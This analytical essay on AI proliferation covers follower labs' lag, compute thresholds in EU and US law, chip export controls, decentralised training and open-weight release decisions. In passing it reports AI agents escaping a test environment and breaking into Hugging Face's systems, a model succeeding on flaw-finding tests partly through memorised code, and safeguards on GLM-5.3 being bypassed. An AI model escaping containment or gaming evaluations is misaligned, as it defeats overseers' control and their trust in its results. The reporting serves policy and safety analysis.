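Results so far show followers catching up with the leaders on old tests but not in general ability. GLM-5.2 nearly matched GPT-5.5 on science questions and competition mathematics, but the average gap on Epoch AI's general index was no smaller in early 2026 than in earlier years. Followers eventually master each set of tasks, but by then the leaders have usually moved on to harder ones.

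### The case for a wider lead

The leaders have far more computing power than the followers. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. In the first half of 2026, its computing bill, excluding the cost of serving customers, was more than 18 times Z.ai's entire research and development budget. American companies are building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each, while export controls and weaker domestic chips hold Chinese companies back. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

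Ho thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. After that, Chinese companies might get more computing power by renting it abroad, smuggling chips or making better ones at home. Even a much larger compute gap would add only months to the lag. If the gap grew from tenfold to thirtyfold and distillation still cut the compute followers need to a third, the formula would put them 12 months behind instead of six.

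Leaders could also keep more of their best work private. Lambert thinks OpenAI and Anthropic very probably have far better models internally than Z.ai or Moonshot. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk. If more companies restrict their strongest capabilities, followers will have weaker models to learn from, and public comparisons will understate the lead. But leaders can't keep everything private, because they need customers to help pay for computing power.

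AI-assisted research could affect the lag more than either of these. A company with more chips can run more copies of its best model to design experiments, write code and look for better training methods. Ho judged in April that the benefits were noticeable at most, but expected them to grow over the next few years. The formula for the lag and the forecast by Gundlach and colleagues both assume that everyone benefits equally from better methods. If leaders use their own models to find those methods and keep them secret, their efficiency will rise faster than their followers', and the lag could grow even if the gap in computing power stays constant.

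Followers can use AI in their research too. Alibaba used Claude to help develop its practice environments and study new model designs. Lambert adds that if AI systems need data from users to improve themselves, companies that release models quickly could have an advantage.

If the lead widened, followers would take longer to reach any particular dangerous capability. Gundlach and colleagues call the period in which large organisations are far ahead a "governance window". During that time, regulators can target a few developers, and those developers can learn to handle a powerful model safely before everyone has one. A small group can also accumulate power during this period.

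## What can controls on computing power still reach?

Controls on computing power can still slow the training of new frontier models and limit how many copies of a model one organisation can run. They have almost no effect on fine-tuning, which takes so little computing that any rule strict enough to cover it would also cover ordinary businesses, universities and hobbyists.

### Large training runs and small ones

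Only a few companies can make the chips that frontier training runs need, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The chips also depend on high-bandwidth memory, which is in short supply. The power these runs use is hard to hide. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) calculates that 350,000 H100s running at full power draw 0.24 gigawatts, about a quarter of what an industrial city of a million people uses.

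Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens takes about two chip-hours, compared with 246 million for Grok 4. No satellite image or electricity bill would reveal the smaller job. The four tests of a control point give nearly opposite results for the two activities:

| Test | Frontier training run | Fine-tuning run |
|---|---|---|
| Few actors | Yes. A handful of developers depend on even fewer chip makers | No. Most firms and many individuals can do it |
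| Visible | Yes. It needs large buildings, a lot of power and bulk purchases of chips | No. It occupies one server for minutes or days |
| Necessary | Yes for a new capability, but not for people who can download a model that has it | Often not. Good instructions or a scaffold may be enough |
| Hard to route around | Partly. Developers can smuggle chips, rent them abroad or distil a rival's model | No. The user can move to another server, another country or a home computer |

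Extended reinforcement learning falls between the two. At the top of the range estimated earlier, it would take 1,000 H100s about 140 days. An authority with access to cloud companies' records could find a job of that size, though the job would look much like the work of many legitimate AI companies.

### Where the law draws the line

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model is among the most advanced if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can argue that its model is less capable than the presumption implies. The Commission can also apply these rules to a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The Commission has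 been able to fine developers since August 2026.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Even then, it has to document only its own changes. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), this rule doesn't apply to the original developer, whose further training counts as part of the same model. The Commission's guidelines aren't legally binding, but it bases its enforcement on them.

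Developers often don't publish their training compute, so the guidelines include a fallback. The law firm Freshfields says a modifier who can't estimate the original model's compute should use a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. This fallback can cover a company that the main rule would exempt. Thomson Reuters' final training run cost less than $450,000, which would buy roughly 2 × 10²³ FLOP at the chip speeds and prices assumed earlier. That is probably less than a third of what Alibaba used to train Qwen3.5, so the main rule would exempt it. But it is six times the lower fallback threshold, so Thomson Reuters could become a provider simply because it couldn't estimate Qwen3.5's training compute.

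California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. New York adopted nearly the same definition in March, when it amended its RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out that the total includes compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so post-training can push a model over the threshold. Read literally, the definition also covers a lightly fine-tuned copy of any model that was already over it. But the heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A small company that modified such a model would mainly have to publish a short report about it.

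The original version of New York's act, from December 2025, covered models distilled from a frontier model if their computing cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra. Distilling R1 into a 32-billion-parameter student cost a few thousand dollars, so the act would not have covered a copy made that way. It might have covered a large company that pretrained its own model and then improved it with answers from a rival's model. The March amendments removed the provision, and neither state now treats distilled models as a separate category.

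Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's earlier bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. It would have counted a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Below that threshold, the original developer would have kept some responsibility for modified copies. At $2 per chip-hour and 25% utilisation, 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $67 million, far more than anyone is known to have spent on modifying another company's model.

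None of these rules reaches cheap repurposing unless the original model is already over the threshold:

| Change to an existing model | EU one-third rule | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | SB 1047 (vetoed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals or teaching a narrow skill | Not covered | Covered only if the original model exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP | Not covered |
| Distillation into a 32-billion-parameter model with 100 billion tokens | Not covered, at about 1% of the student's pretraining | Covered only if the student's total exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP | Not covered |
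| Reinforcement learning with 30% of the original compute | Just under the limit | Covered only if the total exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP | Covered only if the original took at least 10²⁶ FLOP |

GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that builds exploits nearly as well as Mythos Preview, may be under the EU's threshold and is almost certainly far below the American ones. Its base model probably took about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, if it was similar to GLM-5's. Adding 30% for reinforcement learning gives a total of about 9 × 10²⁴. The true figure could be higher, since this estimate leaves out earlier post-training and Z.ai's final stage was very long. If another organisation had done the same reinforcement learning on the public weights of GLM-5.2, it would have stayed just within the one-third rule.

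The American thresholds may also miss some leading closed models. Radar Digital, citing Anthropic's chief science officer, reported that most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If so, those models fall outside both states' definitions.

### How long a threshold keeps covering a capability

Better training methods make every fixed threshold less effective over time. Suppose a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to create today, and the requirement falls by a factor of g each year. After t years it takes

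10²⁶ ÷ gᵗ FLOP.

This reaches 10²⁵ when gᵗ = 10, so

t = 1 ÷ log₁₀(g).

If better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given capability 2.8-fold each year, as Gundlach and colleagues assume, a tenfold reduction takes about 2.2 years (1 ÷ log₁₀ 2.8). A capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP in December 2026 would therefore fall below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in early 2029.

Cheaper chips don't affect this calculation, because they lower the price of each operation but not the number of operations training needs. They would matter for a threshold set in dollars. With hardware also improving 1.4-fold a year, the cost of a given capability would fall tenfold in about 20 months.

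The 2.8 estimate comes from 2024 research that predates reasoning models and mainly describes pretraining, so it may be out of date. The capability would stay above 10²⁵ FLOP for 3.3 years if g were 2, and for 1.7 years if g were 4. Distillation shortens this period further. A developer that cuts the compute it needs by a factor of three by learning from an existing model needs only a further 3.3-fold reduction from better methods, which takes about 14 months at a g of 2.8.

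A regulator could lower the threshold every year to keep up, but it would have to supervise more and more developers. At the prices assumed earlier, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $225 million. After five years of progress at these rates, the same capability would take 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP and cost about $240,000, which thousands of companies and universities could afford.

### The argument over compute thresholds

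*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues for using training compute as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. Supporters of thresholds don't claim that it measures danger precisely. A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, from the planned size of the model and its training data, and an outsider can check the figure against records of chips and electricity. Capability tests are a better guide to danger, but nobody can run them until the model exists, and running them on every small model would waste a lot of effort.

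*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly argues that compute thresholds can trigger scrutiny and some precautions, while separate thresholds for capability and risk serve other purposes. On this account, it doesn't matter much if a harmless model crosses the compute threshold, because its developer does some extra testing and the regulator then takes no further action.

The opposite mistake, missing a dangerous model because it falls below the threshold, is more serious because nobody may examine that model. Heim and Koessler cite the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who in 2024 questioned whether training compute is a good proxy for risk and warned that thresholds could quickly become obsolete. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the ones the bill covered.

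Later developments have mostly supported Hooker. GLM-5.3 became dangerous through targeted practice, without record-breaking amounts of compute. Users can also make up for less training by letting a model work longer. Gundlach and colleagues cite a hypothesis that a model trained with half the compute performs as well if it uses twice as much when it runs. If that is even roughly right, a threshold that counts only training compute will miss a growing share of what a system can do.

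The EU has a partial answer, since the Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP and must adjust the threshold as technology changes. However, somebody has to notice and test the model before it can be designated, and by then its weights may already be public. The definitions in California and New York rely on compute alone.

Regulators could also set the threshold relative to the frontier, for example at a tenth of the computing power used in the largest training run. This would keep the number of regulated developers small, but as training runs grew, the threshold would rise above the computing power needed to produce capabilities that are still dangerous. A relative threshold is therefore useful for early warning of new dangers but does little to stop existing ones from spreading. Any threshold, fixed or relative, is more convincing as a source of early warning, provided the regulator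 can also act on the results of capability tests.

### American chip controls in late 2026

Export controls apply earlier in the process, to the chips. The United States has required licences for selling certain advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but its policy has changed direction several times. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. In January, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), under which officials review applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case. Previously, they presumed that they would deny them.

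By July, the telecoms company ZTE had joined Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance on the list of approved buyers of Nvidia's H200 chips, according to *US gov't allows Chinese telecom giant ZTE to purchase Nvidia H200* (Ferreira, 2026). The US still did not allow sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, and Beijing had the final say on the H200 purchases.

US restrictions on shipping chips to China did not stop Chinese companies from renting American chips in data centres elsewhere. BIS (2026) announced a rule to close this route, which took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers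 have 90 days to get one. Because BIS fears that buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand will pass chips on, the rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to those countries, with an exception for American companies.

BIS defines a large amount as more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of about 15,800, so the limit is equal to about 760 H100s. At 25% utilisation, or 10% for reinforcement learning, a customer just under the limit could do the following:

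| Job | Time on 760 H100s |
|---|---|
| Distillation into a 32-billion-parameter model with 4 billion tokens | About 70 minutes |
| The same with 100 billion tokens | 28 hours |
| Extended reinforcement learning on a model of DeepSeek-R1's scale | 6 days to 6 months |
| A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP | 20 months |
| A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP | 17 years |

The limit would therefore seriously hamper a Chinese company trying to train a frontier model on rented chips, but the company could still fine-tune or distil almost any model. Splitting the work between data centres would not get around the limit, because the rule adds together facilities that are networked to work as one. Renting from several unconnected operators might work, if none of them knew about the others.

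Enforcement has been a bigger problem than the wording of the rules. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. By Long's figures, that much power could run up to 2.2 million H100s, or fewer after allowing for cooling and other equipment. For comparison, OpenAI probably used no more than 100,000 H100s to train GPT-4.5.

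Nanos and colleagues draw part of their evidence from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending there. Some difference is normal, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them first. The category also includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. But servers passing through Malaysia and Indonesia were worth $350,000 to $450,000 on average, which Nanos and colleagues think only AI servers could explain. They estimate that this trade was worth at least about $11 billion in 2026. Their employer sells data on the chip industry and keeps much of its evidence private, so outsiders can check the trade figures more easily than the 1.5-gigawatt figure.

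Some routes to computing power remain legal. Nanos and colleagues note, for example, that a Chinese company may build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

### Whether the controls lengthen the lag

Export controls matter for repurposing because most of the leading open-weight models come from China. If Chinese developers take longer to match a closed model, everyone who relies on their weights has to wait longer too.

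The measured lag shows no clear effect from the controls. While they were in force, the lag on hacking tests shortened from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026, but on Epoch AI's general index it lengthened slightly. Chinese companies were also smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models during this period. These figures therefore reflect controls that were partly evaded, and the lag might have been shorter without any controls.

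*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on 2 December, compares all the computing power installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese firms. It estimates that the American advantage in 2027 would be twelvefold instead of sixfold if Washington stopped smuggling, enforced the new limits on remote access and cancelled the H200 licences.

The formula used earlier for a follower's wait gives a rough conversion into time. For a follower whose effective compute grows 9.4-fold a year, doubling the gap adds

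log(2) ÷ log(9.4) ≈ 0.31 years,

or just under four months. That is about as long as Mythos Preview had been public when Z.ai announced a model with similar exploit-building ability. The conversion assumes that leading Chinese developers would lose computing power in the same proportion as the country as a whole. They might lose less if the government gave them priority.

Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports a broadly consistent forecast that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind because of the combined effects of export controls, domestic chips that are still maturing and the crackdown on distillation. The new rule is too recent to have affected any released model, so the first real evidence will come in 2027.

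Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and other opponents argue that tighter controls will speed up China's efforts to make its own chips and end its dependence on American ones. Huang's company would gain from more sales, but independent experts see the same incentive. Those quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) expect the restrictions to limit access in the short term and to give Beijing another reason to develop advanced chips. Rhodium Group's estimates for 2030 show how much depends on this:

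| US advantage in computing power, 2030 | China struggles to expand chip production | China expands it successfully |
|---|---|---|
| US sells chips and allows controlled remote access | 5 times | 3 times |
| US enforces strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

For any given level of Chinese chip production, strict controls leave the US further ahead. But if the controls caused China to succeed, and it would have struggled without them, the US would have the same fivefold advantage in 2030 with or without them. Huang's argument holds only if the effect is about that strong, which seems unlikely because Beijing is already trying hard to become self-reliant. Even if it were, strict controls would still have given the US some extra time in 2027 and 2028.

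Anthropic and other supporters of strict controls also want that time because they think AI may soon be able to build its own successors, and that the US can slow down for safety only if China does too. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that the controls would hold back.

### Running many copies

Running AI models for many users takes a lot of chips, as training does. By Downing's figures, Anthropic could have spent almost $3 billion on computing to serve its customers in the first half of 2026. Someone who downloads a model gets the weights for free but has to pay to run each copy.

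This gives controls on chips a second use. Heim and Koessler mention thresholds based on how much computing infrastructure somebody has, which would cover running models as well as training them. The American limit on remote access also covers both uses, applying to the total computing that a data centre, or a group of linked ones, provides to Chinese companies.

A limit of this kind restricts only very large operations. A model like GLM-5, with 40 billion active parameters, needs about 80 billion floating-point calculations to produce a token. At 10% utilisation, 760 H100s could produce about 940,000 tokens a second, enough for almost 19,000 copies each writing 50 tokens a second. Long inputs would reduce the number of copies, but it would probably stay in the thousands. At $2 per chip-hour, the chips would cost about $1,500 an hour.

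How much protection controls on computing power offer depends on the type of harm. A state that wanted millions of AI agents to search for software flaws or run its research programmes would need enough chips for controls to affect it, but a criminal attacking one poorly defended company would not. In AISI's simulated network, a full-length attack with GLM-5.2 cost $46.

### Training across many sites

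Most of these controls assume that large training runs happen in large data centres. A developer that spreads a run over several of its own sites does not escape them, because it still has to buy the chips and the sites remain visible. It would be harder to control a run spread over thousands of computers with different owners, connected by the ordinary internet.

Long, whose company Pluralis Research works on this kind of training, describes the obstacles. Chips in a data centre can exchange about 200 gigabytes a second, compared with 0.1 gigabytes over a standard internet connection. The system must also split up a model too large for any one machine, cope with computers that join and leave, use hardware of different speeds and withstand sabotage by participants. By the end of 2024, researchers had solved most of these problems separately. One team trained a model with a billion parameters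 over connections much slower than those in data centres, losing only about 20% of the usual speed. But no system combined all the necessary features for a model with 100 billion parameters or more.

Finding enough computers is another difficulty. The largest volunteer network, Folding@home, briefly reached 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second in March 2020, when people lent their computers to research on COVID-19. Even without any losses, it would have needed 2.6 years at that speed to perform 10²⁶ operations. Payment could attract far more computing power. Bitcoin miners, who are paid for their computing, used an average of about 17 gigawatts of electricity in 2022, roughly 70 times as much as 350,000 H100s would use. However, much of their equipment can only mine, so it couldn't be used to train AI.

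Reinforcement learning should be easier than pretraining to spread across separate computers, because they can generate attempts at tasks without constant communication. A group that started from published weights could then skip pretraining and divide reinforcement learning, the most expensive kind of repurposing, among many owners of small amounts of computing power, none of whom would cross a threshold alone.

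Long calls the main danger the "No-Off Problem", meaning that no single participant or authority could stop a model that a network trained and ran collectively. He nevertheless expects decentralised training to reduce risk overall, because more people could see how the model was developed and have a say in it. That openness might help outsiders spot a dangerous project, but to stop it they would have to persuade or force thousands of owners in many countries to switch off their machines.

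## Is the decision to release weights the last point of full control?

For a single model, the decision to release weights is almost the last point of full control. The developer can change who uses the model and on what terms until it releases the weights, after which it can only ask people to cooperate. But a dangerous capability rarely depends on one model. Several developers can reach the same level within months of each other, and each decides for itself whether to release.

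### What a developer gives up

A developer that keeps its weights can watch for misuse, ban accounts, repair bypassed safeguards, and withdraw the model. These powers are imperfect, and people still used thousands of fraudulent accounts to distill Claude, but they let a developer correct its mistakes. AISI points out that releasing the weights ends all of these powers permanently.

In their Reuters coverage of GLM-5.3's launch, Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained it to reject malicious tasks. Of these protections, only the training is built into the weights that people download, and fine-tuning can undo it.

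A developer can still attach a licence to the weights it releases. IT之家 reports that GLM-5.3's licence allows local use, fine-tuning and commercial use, and requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model to others as a service. A large cloud company would probably comply, but a criminal would ignore the licence. Z.ai's model card on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, shows about 410,000 downloads in one month, along with 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones. Many of the downloads may be repeats, but plenty of copies would remain if Z.ai took its page down.

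### The value of waiting

A developer that waits can still release its model next month, whereas one that releases today can't reverse the decision. Waiting is therefore valuable whenever the developer might learn something that would change its mind. Suppose that

- p is the probability that release would do serious harm,
- L is the net loss if it does,
- q is the chance that another month of testing would reveal the danger and stop the release, and
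- b is the benefit the public loses by getting the model a month later.

Waiting a month is then worthwhile if

p × q × L > b.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 1% chance of a $5 billion loss and a 50% chance (q) of catching the danger before release. The expected saving is $25 million, so a month's delay is worthwhile if the public would gain less than that from using the model for the month. If q is zero, because the tests are uninformative or the developer would release the model whatever they found, the expected saving is also zero. A delay could then help only by giving defenders time to prepare.

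A developer could repeat this argument every month. There is always more to learn, so a developer that relied on it alone might never release anything. It helps to decide in advance which test results would be good enough. Delay can also do permanent damage, for example if attackers exploit a software flaw that defenders would have found with the model.

### When somebody else will release anyway

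The usual reply is that one developer's restraint achieves little. By Barry's figures, GLM-5.3 was only six to seven months behind closed models at hacking. Nathan Lambert, quoted in TraeAI's repost of a Wired article, called it another step towards the "inevitable proliferation" of strong hacking capabilities.

Let s be the chance that a rival will soon publish a similar model regardless. The expected saving from waiting falls to

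p × q × L × (1 − s).

If a rival has an 80% chance of releasing its model, the $25 million in the example becomes $5 million. But the public's loss from waiting shrinks by the same proportion, because people could use the rival's model instead. A likely rival release therefore reduces both the benefit and the harm of one developer's choice, which is no reason to prefer release. The developer's own loss from waiting does not shrink, because its customers go to the rival, and this may be why the argument appeals to companies more than it should.

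The reply also assumes the rival's schedule is fixed, but a release can speed rivals up by giving them weights to fine-tune and a model to distill.

Even a few months' delay can be useful. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. According to Fasano and colleagues, trusted defenders used Anthropic's model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Anthropic is judging its own policy, and finding a flaw is only the first step towards fixing it. Still, Anthropic benefited substantially from holding its model back, even though it expected a rival to catch up.

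### What a release adds

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging open-weight models by their marginal risk. This is the risk a model adds to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other existing tools. Their framework has six steps:

1. Specify the threat, including who would attack and how.
2. Estimate the existing risk without open-weight models.
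3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily defenders could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

When Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to earlier studies of misuse, they found that most had skipped some steps. The evidence was too limited to establish the marginal risk for most threats, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. They thought the marginal risk was clearer for fake sexual images, which people were already making with open-weight image models.

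The second step often lowers the estimate. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers can already find many of the same bugs without models like Mythos. Closed models also help dangerous people. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria use AI, mostly closed models, to plan attacks.

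The framework works less well for a series of releases. Three open-weight models came out in the summer of 2026, each better than the last at writing programs that attack through software flaws. Z.ai's model card gives these scores on two tests of that skill:

| Model | ExploitBench score | Points added since the previous model | ExploitGym tasks solved in six hours, out of 869 |
|---|---|---|---|
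| GLM-5.2 (June) | 24.4 | – | 39 |
| Kimi K3 (July) | 32.2 | 7.8 | 70 |
| GLM-5.3 (August) | 54.4 | 22.2 | 130 |

Imagine a regulator that blocks any model scoring more than ten points above the best one already available. Kimi K3 passes and GLM-5.3 fails. But if Z.ai had first published intermediate versions scoring 40 and 47, every step would have been below ten points and GLM-5.3 would have passed as well. In general, if r₀ is the starting level of risk and rₙ is the level after n releases, the additions sum to

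(r₁ − r₀) + (r₂ − r₁) + … + (rₙ − rₙ₋₁) = rₙ − r₀.

Many releases can together add a lot to what attackers can do, even if each adds only a little. A regulator could account for this by comparing every model with the tools available on a fixed date. GLM-5.3 would then have added 30 points to the June level. But another model with the same score of 54 in September would look just as dangerous, even though attackers could already download GLM-5.3 and blocking the new model would protect hardly anyone.

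Marginal risk indicates whether blocking a particular model would help, while the total risk added since a fixed date indicates whether the situation has become serious enough for a collective response, such as faster software patching or a rule that binds all developers.

Test scores are also an imperfect measure of risk. The security firm Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source programs. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that memorised code played a part in about 80% of the successful attempts that Irregular examined. The model may therefore do worse on private software it has never seen. Irregular saw the same behaviour in closed models, so this doesn't necessarily widen the gap between open and closed models.

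### Kimi K3's assessment and release

UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government institutes, published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, a week after Moonshot announced the model and four days before the company's deadline for releasing the weights. They found that Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models, although it completed one of ten attacks on a simulated network. They also found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits or attack the network.

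The assessment was preliminary. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes could run only some of their tests, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark. They also switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which are on in the public versions, to measure the models' full capabilities. An attacker choosing between a restricted American model and an unrestricted Kimi K3 would therefore see a smaller difference than the scores suggest, and might prefer Kimi K3.

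Moonshot then released the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The institutes could inform the public and other governments but had no authority to make a company in Beijing delay the release.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* took the test results as a sign that alarm about open-weight models might exceed the threat. That conclusion was reasonable for Kimi K3, which had done poorly at building exploits. It became less reassuring about open-weight models in general when Z.ai announced the much stronger GLM-5.3 only 18 days after Moonshot's deadline.

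It is hard to tell whether Moonshot's Kimi K3 has caused any harm. In the week GLM-5.3 was announced, Axios reported that researchers at the firm Dream had found open-source AI agents used in an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government, but Axios did not link the attack to Kimi K3. A developer can search its own records for misuse of a closed model, but it has no records of what people do with a downloaded model they run privately, so a lack of known incidents is weak evidence of safety.

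### What GLM-5.3's delay achieved

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the delay was for safety evaluation and security hardening. Selected security partners would test the model in controlled settings first. Z.ai published the weights on schedule on 28 August.

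Accounts differ on who could use the model in the meantime. Axios describes access for selected partners only, while *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists public subscriptions from $18 a month. If ordinary customers did have access, the partners' head start was smaller than Axios's account suggests, although Z.ai could still monitor those customers. Z.ai also published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, during the delay.

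The safeguards in the released GLM-5.3 model were weak. Irregular tested the official weights in 13 simulated attacks, and the model refused none of them. In the three it completed, it broke out of a single compromised application, reached internal services and coordinated work across several machines. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques all failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for a competitor, but Irregular's result supports their finding that the safeguards were weak. Any hardening Z.ai did in those two weeks did not make the model reliably refuse to help with attacks.

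The delay also didn't produce an independent government assessment before the release. CAISI published its evaluation on 17 September, 20 days after the release. On the day of the announcement, Z.ai published a list of more than 2,400 flaws that its models had found in other people's software, over 1,000 of them serious or critical. Because the list was published that day, it wasn't a result of the delay.

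The partners may have repaired some systems or privately warned Z.ai about problems. The delay added 14 days to the 129 that had already passed since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, an increase of about 11%. Z.ai gave no public sign that it would have withheld the weights after a bad result. If it would have released them regardless, q in the earlier formula is zero.

The delay may matter more as a precedent. Z.ai, a leading open-weight developer, publicly treated hacking ability as a reason to wait, and an expert quoted by Baptista and Chen saw this as evidence that Chinese risk management was "becoming more sophisticated". OpenAI and Anthropic go further by requiring organisations to register for access to their strongest hacking models, with no end date. Z.ai could not have kept such a requirement in place and also released the weights. It acknowledged that it would have no control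 over how people modified or used the model after release.

### The benefits of open weights

Z.ai defended the release by arguing that attackers should not be the only ones to benefit from openness. It wanted open-source maintainers and small security teams to have strong tools without needing approval from an American company.

An incident in the summer of 2026 supports this. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Axios, safeguards on American frontier models stopped them from helping Hugging Face investigate, so the company used GLM-5.2. It is hard for a filter to distinguish defence from attack because an investigator has to study the same malicious code as an attacker. A closed developer could solve this by approving investigators in advance, but that is little help to a company that has not applied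 before it discovers a breach.

Another advantage is privacy, because a hospital or law firm that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send its data to the developer. AISI adds that the developer can't change or discontinue a model that somebody else is running, which makes it a dependable base for other products. Thomson Reuters relied on this when it adapted Alibaba's model.

Researchers need weights to study what happens inside a model, and some of AISI's safety research depends on them. Public weights also let CAISI test GLM-5.2 on its own servers. A developer could share weights privately with a few laboratories under contract instead, but that would exclude most researchers and let the developer choose who scrutinizes its model.

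The clearest market evidence is for competition. In July, Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. The chief technology officer of Mozilla, which has long promoted open software, told Axios that cheaper models can do many routine tasks for as little as a fiftieth of the price. OpenRouter's customers use hosted models, so these figures are stronger evidence of low prices than of private use.

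They also suggest that delaying only the most capable models would hurt most users little, since routine office work doesn't need them. The delay would mainly hurt defenders and researchers who need the strongest models, but those groups are small enough for developers to give them early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Dario Amodei takes a position between restriction and openness. According to Semafor, he wrote that open models "potentially present a higher risk" but suggested testing all powerful models, including closed ones.

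### Theft as release without a decision

A developer that never publishes its weights can still lose control of them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research organisation RAND, identifies 38 ways to steal a model. Thieves could exploit flaws in the developer's software, use an employee's password, tamper with hardware before delivery, or bribe or threaten staff.

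Nevo and colleagues match five levels of security to five levels of attacker. The weakest attacker is an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000. The middle level is a group such as a criminal syndicate, with ten experienced professionals, several months and up to $1 million. A typical operation by a leading state's cyber agency might involve 100 people for a year and cost up to $10 million. The strongest attacker is a state that makes the theft a top priority, with 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion. They judged in 2024 that no developer could yet protect a model against an operation of that size, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

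Theft can therefore be another way to avoid the cost of creating a model. A $10 million operation would cost about a fiftieth of the estimated cost of Grok 4's training run. The thief would not get the developer's staff or research, but would have everything needed to run and fine-tune the model.

Because model weights are so large, a developer can slow their theft by limiting how fast data leaves its network. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1,400 gigabytes at four bits each. Copying them takes just over three hours at one gigabit a second but 13 days at 10 megabits a second, which gives security staff much longer to notice. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* describes limits of this kind that Anthropic introduced in 2025. They don't stop an insider who can carry the weights out on a hard drive.

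Sharing weights with a small group also risks a leak. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted the weights on the forum 4chan. Z.ai gave its partners access in controlled settings, which was safer than sending them copies, but this made little difference because anyone could download the model two weeks later.

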